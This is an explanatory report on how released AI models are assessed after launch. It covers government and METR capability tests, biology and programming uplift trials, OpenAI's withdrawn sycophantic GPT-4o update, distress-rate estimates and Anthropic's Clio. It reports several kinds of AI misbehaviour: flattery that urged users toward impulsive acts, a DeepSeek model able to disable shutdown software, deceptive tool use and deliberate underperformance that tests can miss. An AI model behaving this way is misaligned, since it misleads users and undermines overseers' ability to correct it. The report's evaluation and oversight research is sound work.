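CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which suggests that it had installed the model correctly. Its assessment differed from DeepSeek's because of the choice of benchmarks, which CAISI made before seeing any scores. V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on several public tests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro to familiar tests, or PortBench may require skills that those tests don't measure. CAISI's results do not show which explanation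 is correct.

DeepSeek's technical report came out before CAISI's evaluation, so a reader needs both documents to see the discrepancy. Safety claims are harder to compare because developers may publish no figures. In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found no self-reported results on hacking ability, agent hijacking or safeguards.

CAISI itself found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that the model refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, comparable overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

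A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot was not yet due to release the weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a selection of tests. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems.

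GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, in the first CAISI report and 24% in the joint one. A difference of two or three points between models may therefore mean little.

Later results suggest that the gap has narrowed. In *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in October that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the leading American model on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, on 100 exploit-building tasks. Willison (2026) quotes the results: GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, could also run this test without asking Z.ai.

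### What testers may miss

METR spent less than a week eliciting R1's best performance and about one working day on each model in the June report. It said it could not be confident that it had found the full extent of the models' abilities. Its February report is inconsistent on how much this matters. In one place METR guesses that much more elicitation would not change the results significantly, and in another it guesses that basic training for agent work could improve V3 significantly.

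Users can also get more from a cheap model by running it more than once. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so two tries raise a 50% chance to 75%. In a forum post, louismegatron used this formula to argue that Chinese models, run twice, could match leading Western ones at lower cost. The argument assumes that a model does not fail the same way each time and that the user can recognise a successful attempt. When both assumptions hold, METR's single-attempt figures understate what a user could achieve.

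These are reasons to read METR's estimates as minimums. Open weights allow other researchers to try harder to draw out the model's capabilities, including by training it further, which ARC could not do with GPT-4 in 2023.

Evaluators also cannot see how DeepSeek trained its models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that the company gives no information about how it crawls the web for data. Unpublished questions can reveal memorisation, which was the aim of METR's check on GPQA, but they cannot show whether a model is hiding an ability. METR says that its tests are not robust to a model that deliberately underperforms. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in the models' behaviour and security. A developer's own records might help evaluators find hidden behaviour,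 but developers' tests can miss it too.

### A government testing a rival's products

CAISI's work on DeepSeek has an obvious political side. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". A member of Congress used the report to seek support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

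CAISI's figures are more favourable to DeepSeek than what Lutnick said. In scores CAISI published in December 2025, V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison, on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two hacking tests. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these results if it wanted only to discredit Chinese models.

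Evaluators with no stake in American policy have also found safety problems. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had better safeguards than earlier ones but could still disable software intended to shut it down. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published that November. Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These results support the general concern about safeguards but do not confirm CAISI's figures.

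A government can also delay its own findings. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that indecisive leadership at the Commerce Department kept the results unpublished for months. The Kimi K3 assessment came out much faster, but in August 2026 the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained to the department that CAISI had no leader. METR may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

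## Randomized trials of people using released models

When METR or CAISI tests a model, evaluators give it tasks through a harness and score what it does. A person using the same model has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice, and could have used a search engine instead. Uplift trials therefore measure what people achieve with the model's help.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

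Benchmark scores in biology suggest that models could already help people a great deal, though the scores may overstate how much they would help a beginner. Human experts average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems in text and images. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language. A beginner would probably ask something vaguer and might believe a wrong answer.

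A trial directly compares people who use a model with people who don't. If *p*₁ is the share who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, researchers can express uplift as the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or as the ratio *p*₁ / *p*₀. Rises from 5% to 10% and from 40% to 45% are both gains of 5 percentage points, but the ratio is 2 in the first case and about 1.1 in the second.

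In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the model. If people chose for themselves, the more skilled or motivated might all choose the same group. Small groups can still differ by chance, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants worked only with harmless materials.

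The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. All took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all with the companies' safety filters turned off. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using AI tools.

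Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and each of the five task descriptions gave only the goal. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began. The staff who assessed samples did not know which group had produced them. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had supplied too little material to reach the original one.

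The trial was independent of any single developer, but not of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of AI developers, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board. Staff from several developers also helped with the design. According to the paper, funders had no authority over it.

### What the null result excludes

Four of the 77 people with both models and the internet completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

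The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not make novices more than about 2.6 times as likely to finish, but it doesn't rule out a doubling or a three-quarters fall in that likelihood.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.15. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. It did rule out the assumed gain of 21.6 percentage points, because four successes among 77 people make a true success rate above about 13% unlikely.

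The trial was this imprecise because the work proved much harder than expected. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had also overestimated the success rates, predicting 12% without models and 27% with them. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The model group did better on some secondary results. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but the researchers made several such analyses without correcting for multiple comparisons. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

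Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the benefit is probably modest, though the data are also consistent with no benefit.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Heavier model use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

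### The written-plan trial in the Claude Opus 4 card

Few developers had published uplift trials of their own. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, lists only one, from Anthropic. Anthropic reported it in the Claude Opus 4 card in May 2025, a month before the laboratory trial began, and its result looks very different from the laboratory trial's.

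| | Hong and colleagues | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 card |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Groups of 8–10 outside contractors |
| Task | Laboratory work with harmless materials | A written plan for acquiring a biological weapon |
| Time allowed | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to two days |
| Models | Any from three developers, safety filters off | Claude with safeguards removed |
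| Measure | Share completing three core tasks | Average score on an expert rubric |
| Without a model | 6.6% | 25% ± 13% |
| With a model | 5.2% | 63% ± 13% |
| Conclusion | No significant difference | 2.53 times the control score; stricter safeguards might be needed |

Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic judged it too close to that threshold to rule out danger and released the model with stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic did not apply these safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4, whose uplift was 1.70 times.

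Those thresholds were a poor fit for the trial. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, below the upper threshold. The groups were also so small that the measured ratio of 2.53 is very uncertain. If both averages were off by the full 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Anthropic's caution was still reasonable on this evidence.

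Both results can be true because the trials measured different things. The rubric credited each correct part of a plan, while a laboratory task counted only if the participant completed it. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made at least one critical error, so a group could more than double its score without anyone producing a plan that would succeed. Hong and colleagues similarly found that people with models got further through the steps but did not finish more often.

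The work also required different skills. A model can write much of a plan, but it cannot handle cells or judge by eye whether they are healthy. Safeguards may also explain some of the difference. Only the filters were turned off for participants in the laboratory, so the models may still have refused some requests because of how developers had trained them.

The two ratios would be consistent even if they measured the same thing, since 2.53 is within the laboratory trial's interval. A reader of the Opus 4 card could conclude that the model helps people write better plans. The card describes text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations.

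Anthropic had already run a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people attempted basic procedures, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). People with Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many experts thought. The larger trial only partly supports that idea, because novices grew cells more easily than expected but very few completed the whole sequence.

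Anthropic's later trials still test written work but use more expert participants. For the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the 10 using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The comparison group, which had only the internet, included six people.

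### Software developers who thought they were faster

Trials can also contradict what users believe about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

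When tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, each programmer serves as their own comparison, so a trial can be informative with only 16 people. But this also gives programmers a reason to withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI, which caused problems later.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The interval narrowly excludes any average speedup for these people and tasks.

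The result depends heavily on the setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task chosen by the company and found that AI features reduced the time spent on it by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. METR's programmers were working on code they already knew well, where an assistant may help less.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include a slowdown, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of any speedup.

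By then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would otherwise take 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

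METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup because the people and tasks missing from its data are the ones likely to gain most. An outside analysis of that data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also suggests this. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, though the speedup on tasks that were never submitted cannot be calculated.

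METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials that assign each programmer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but it would deter even more programmers who rely on AI from taking part.

Surveys are quicker and easier to run than trials. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median threefold speedup from AI tools. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the value AI added to their work than any other group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind. Such self-reported figures are poor evidence of uplift, because participants in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

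### Results about last year's models

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last laboratory session. OpenAI had released GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, so participants barely used it. When the results were published, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its first trial more quickly, in July 2025, using data collected between February and June, but Anthropic had replaced the Claude models used in the trial before data collection finished.

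This limits what the trials can show about current models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, the company wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain", according to WDBO, a US news outlet.

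Developers can start trials before release, but they face the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on an earlier snapshot because they took too long to repeat on the final model, and it used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar abilities. Model cards tend to contain the less realistic kind of trial, such as two days of writing, because eight weeks of laboratory work usually can't fit into a release schedule.

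Developers also reuse old trials. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the Opus 4 result, clearly marked as such, as evidence for Opus 4.6 because it had not repeated the trial. The company reserves these expensive studies for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards, since stronger models get the stricter safeguards anyway. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it means the most capable models may have no uplift figure of their own.

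Anthropic helped fund the laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, and in September 2025 it wrote that the results would be important to its assessment of risk. The risk report's summary of biological capabilities does not cite the results, possibly because the report and the results both date from February. The Mythos Preview card came out two months later. In the card's introduction to the biology tests, Anthropic describes laboratory skill as hard to quantify and says it is supporting longer-term studies of it, but does not mention the trial.

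The risk report's discussion of automated research also omits METR's programming trial. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. In its May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had found such answers to be badly calibrated.

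## ChatGPT's sycophantic update and what real conversations showed

Uplift trials take months and involve a few hundred people at most. Developers can also study real conversations with a released model, where a common fault may show up within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. OpenAI has since measured flattery and signs of mental distress in real conversations and published some of the results.

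### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. This version was noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy in AI as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

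About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early use and reading feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

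The cause was probably how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish experiments separating the effect of each change.

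### The checks before release

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks, including an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
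| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of that work was part of the release process, so no sycophancy score could block a launch. The expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

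OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against favourable numbers and went with the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it counted users' approval, as the training had. A model that had learned to win approval in training would also do well in the test.

OpenAI published no system card for the update. It publishes cards for big launches and had expected this change to be subtle. It did not announce the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to explain the known limitations of smaller updates.

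### Flattery in the GPT-5 card

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI took conversations resembling real use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. It then measured the result in two ways.

The first evaluation was offline and used a fixed set of messages chosen because they could lead to a bad response. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, its successor gpt-5-main 0.052, and the slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking 0.040. The second evaluation used real traffic from early A/B tests. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

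A fall from 0.145 to 0.052 is a 64% reduction, so the two methods agree fairly well. But OpenAI described the online figures as preliminary and gave only the relative change, so readers cannot tell how often GPT-5 still flatters people. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn.

*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card on the forum LessWrong, accepts that less blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but raises the concern that training against the flattery people notice will eventually produce flattery they don't notice. OpenAI's figures cannot settle this, because a model trained to get a low sycophancy score should get one whether it has stopped flattering or learned to flatter less noticeably.

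OpenAI also looked for factual errors by having a grading model with web access check answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT use. According to figures OpenAI published with the card, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor o3. The rate was 11.6% for gpt-5-main, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. People who checked the grader's work agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to be right more often than the people. This is plausible for a grader that can look things up, but the conclusion relies on OpenAI's assessment of its own grader.

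OpenAI checked for deception, meaning answers that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, with a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. In a large set of conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. Using a separate internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of flagged cases were deceptive (the monitor's precision) and that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive cases (its recall). Precision falls as deception gets rarer, so the 81% figure applies to real use only if deception is about as common there as in the internal dataset.

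### Estimates of users in distress

When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that emotional dependence and mental distress were hard to measure, partly because they seemed uncommon among its users. The Microsoft AI Red Team, which tested gpt-5-thinking before release, had found that the model had room to improve in how it responded to some people in apparent distress. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle such conversations better, and on 27 October it published two documents about the change.

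OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on test conversations showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% with the August version to 92.6%. On emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI built these tests around cases its models had been handling badly, so the scores do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

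Only the companion post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimates how many users show signs of distress. The last column below applies these estimates to 700 million weekly users, the number in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 490,000 |
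| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | about 1,050,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1,050,000 |

The rows overlap, because one person can show more than one sign, so adding them up would count some people twice.

The size of the improvement depends on the measurement. For conversations about psychosis and mania, OpenAI estimated that undesirable responses fell by 65% in real traffic. In the addendum's difficult test, they fell from 72.7% to 7.4%, a reduction of about 90%. Clinicians who compared 677 responses found 39% fewer undesirable ones, but they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. They also disagreed fairly often about what a good response was, with agreement ranging from 71% to 77% across the three subjects.

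### Why rare conditions are hard to count

To produce estimates like these, OpenAI writes a detailed guide to the signs of a problem and has outside clinicians review it. An automated system then flags conversations that seem to match. A system that flags only the clearest cases misses many people, but one that flags more also picks up people who are fine. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

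An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 1,000 of them (0.1%) are in crisis. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |

Only about 8% of the flagged users are in crisis. Counting flags would therefore give a crisis rate of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate. Even if the false-positive rate were cut to 0.1%, the count would still be nearly twice what it should be.

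Analysts can correct for this if they know how the detector performs. If *q* is the share of users flagged, *s* the share of real cases caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the true rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With the numbers above, the formula gives exactly 0.1%, but it needs a very accurate value for *f*. If the analysts believed the false-positive rate was 0.95% when it was really 1%, they would estimate that 0.16% of users were in crisis. If they believed it was 1.05%, they would estimate 0.04%. To measure *f* with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, they would have to run the detector on about 40,000 conversations already known to be free of crisis.

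OpenAI did not publish its detector's false-positive rate, the size of its sample or any correction it made, but it did warn that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. The figures are good evidence that a small fraction of a very large user base shows signs of serious distress. They are too uncertain to show whether psychosis is half as common among users as suicidal planning, or whether either is becoming more common. They also depend on what people type, which is an imperfect measure because some users in crisis never mention it and a worrying message is not enough to diagnose someone.

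### Replaying old conversations with a new model

By March 2026 OpenAI was also using real conversations before a model's release to predict how it would behave. In a pilot described in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, deleted the last answer in each and had GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new one. An automated system then labelled the new answers.

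From this, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100. OpenAI expects a lower violation rate in the actual product, because the estimate ignores other safeguards. It ran the same check for several kinds of deception, including one found in an earlier model, which had used a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

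Replaying real conversations gives a much better idea of what to expect in use than the deliberately difficult tests do. But OpenAI treats it mainly as a way to notice large deteriorations, because people's habits change and a replay cannot fully reproduce the original setting. The new model also writes only the last answer in each conversation, so one that encouraged a delusion a little more at each turn might look harmless if its predecessor had handled the earlier turns well. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI therefore also runs long conversations with simulated users and checks every answer.

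Both methods require someone to have decided what to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI had plenty of data and no measure of sycophancy.

### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio partly to find patterns that nobody had thought to test for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it lets analysts study large numbers of conversations without reading them. Suppose a nurse in a small town pastes in her CV and asks Claude for help applying to a particular hospital. Clio would handle the conversation roughly like this:

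1. A model summarises the conversation and leaves out private details. The summary might be "revise a CV for a job in health care".
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model looks at samples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. The nurse's conversation might end up in "Revise CVs and job applications".
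5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information. This includes anything that would identify a small business or village.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's grouping on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, so its accuracy on them may be somewhat lower. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final groups contained private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined how private information might be extracted from Clio's output, so the audit does not guarantee privacy. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

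Anthropic's safety staff have used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable by itself, but the accounts belonged to an automated network, which Anthropic banned. After Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, staff ran Clio on sessions that used this ability to look for harms they had not anticipated.

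Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's automated safety classifiers, which were flagging people who wanted help with their CVs or were discussing how much damage their Dungeons & Dragons characters could do. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

Privacy protections are weaker in safety investigations, where Anthropic does not use the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This is hard to avoid if the aim is to ban someone, but it means the published description of Clio's privacy layers applies to research on usage and not to enforcement.

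Clio is poorly suited to finding rare events. Tamkin and colleagues write that it would not pick out a single case of extreme misuse, and that failing to find a pattern does not prove it is absent. Clio would be more useful for a problem like the April flattery, which affected a great many conversations.

### What people use the models for

Methods of this kind have made very large usage studies possible. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers the use of ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Most of its authors worked with OpenAI's economic research team, and one, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard. OpenAI says the study analyzed 1.5 million conversations, while the HBS AI Institute describes a sample of about 1.1 million. An automated system classified the messages,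 and nobody on the research team saw their contents.

Most conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing. Use for work grew over the period, but other uses grew faster. Early users were disproportionately male, but that gap had narrowed greatly by 2025. Testing before release could not have produced these findings.

Anthropic regularly publishes studies of how people use Claude. Earlier studies each relied on a week of data. For its March report, for example, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day, which revealed patterns that a single week would miss. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

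Anthropic also classified what conversations produced. About 93% of those in its chat and Cowork products yielded an identifiable output, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). How much people delegated depended on the product. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had a single human prompt. As more use moves to long tasks of that kind, the user's prompts reveal less about what the model did.

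### What happens after the conversation

A chat log doesn't record what happens after the user stops typing. If ChatGPT suggested calling a crisis line, the log doesn't show whether the person called, and if Claude wrote a report, it doesn't show whether anyone checked the figures or acted on them. The log also doesn't show what the same person asked another company's model, or what they would have done without an AI model.

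Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap with a survey, linking the answers of about 9,700 respondents to their usage data. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample does not represent the general population, since roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. The survey also records opinions, which can be as mistaken as those of METR's programmers.

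How often people use a model for a task is also a poor guide to how much the task matters. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a November 2026 study in which Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. Yet scientists in an accompanying survey ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above it in importance to their results.

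### Who can study the logs

Only the company that runs a model has the full record of its use. Outsiders can repeat some of METR's tests on DeepSeek's models, but they can't repeat OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep usage data private. Tamkin and colleagues mention that competitors could use it to learn about a company's customers.

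Privacy is a good reason for companies not to hand over the logs, though their own staff and contractors may see more than users expect. Using leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information.

Researchers have found two ways to get conversations without the company's help. One is to offer people something in return. For WildChat, researchers gave people free access to chatbots in exchange for permission to collect their conversations anonymously. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used the latest version of this dataset, which runs from April 2023 to July 2025 and includes 37,845 conversations linked to Australia. Because the dataset is public, anyone can read the full text and check the analysis. But the people who accept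 such an offer may not be typical. When Anthropic ran Clio on WildChat, it found an unusually large number of requests to write prompts for image generators.

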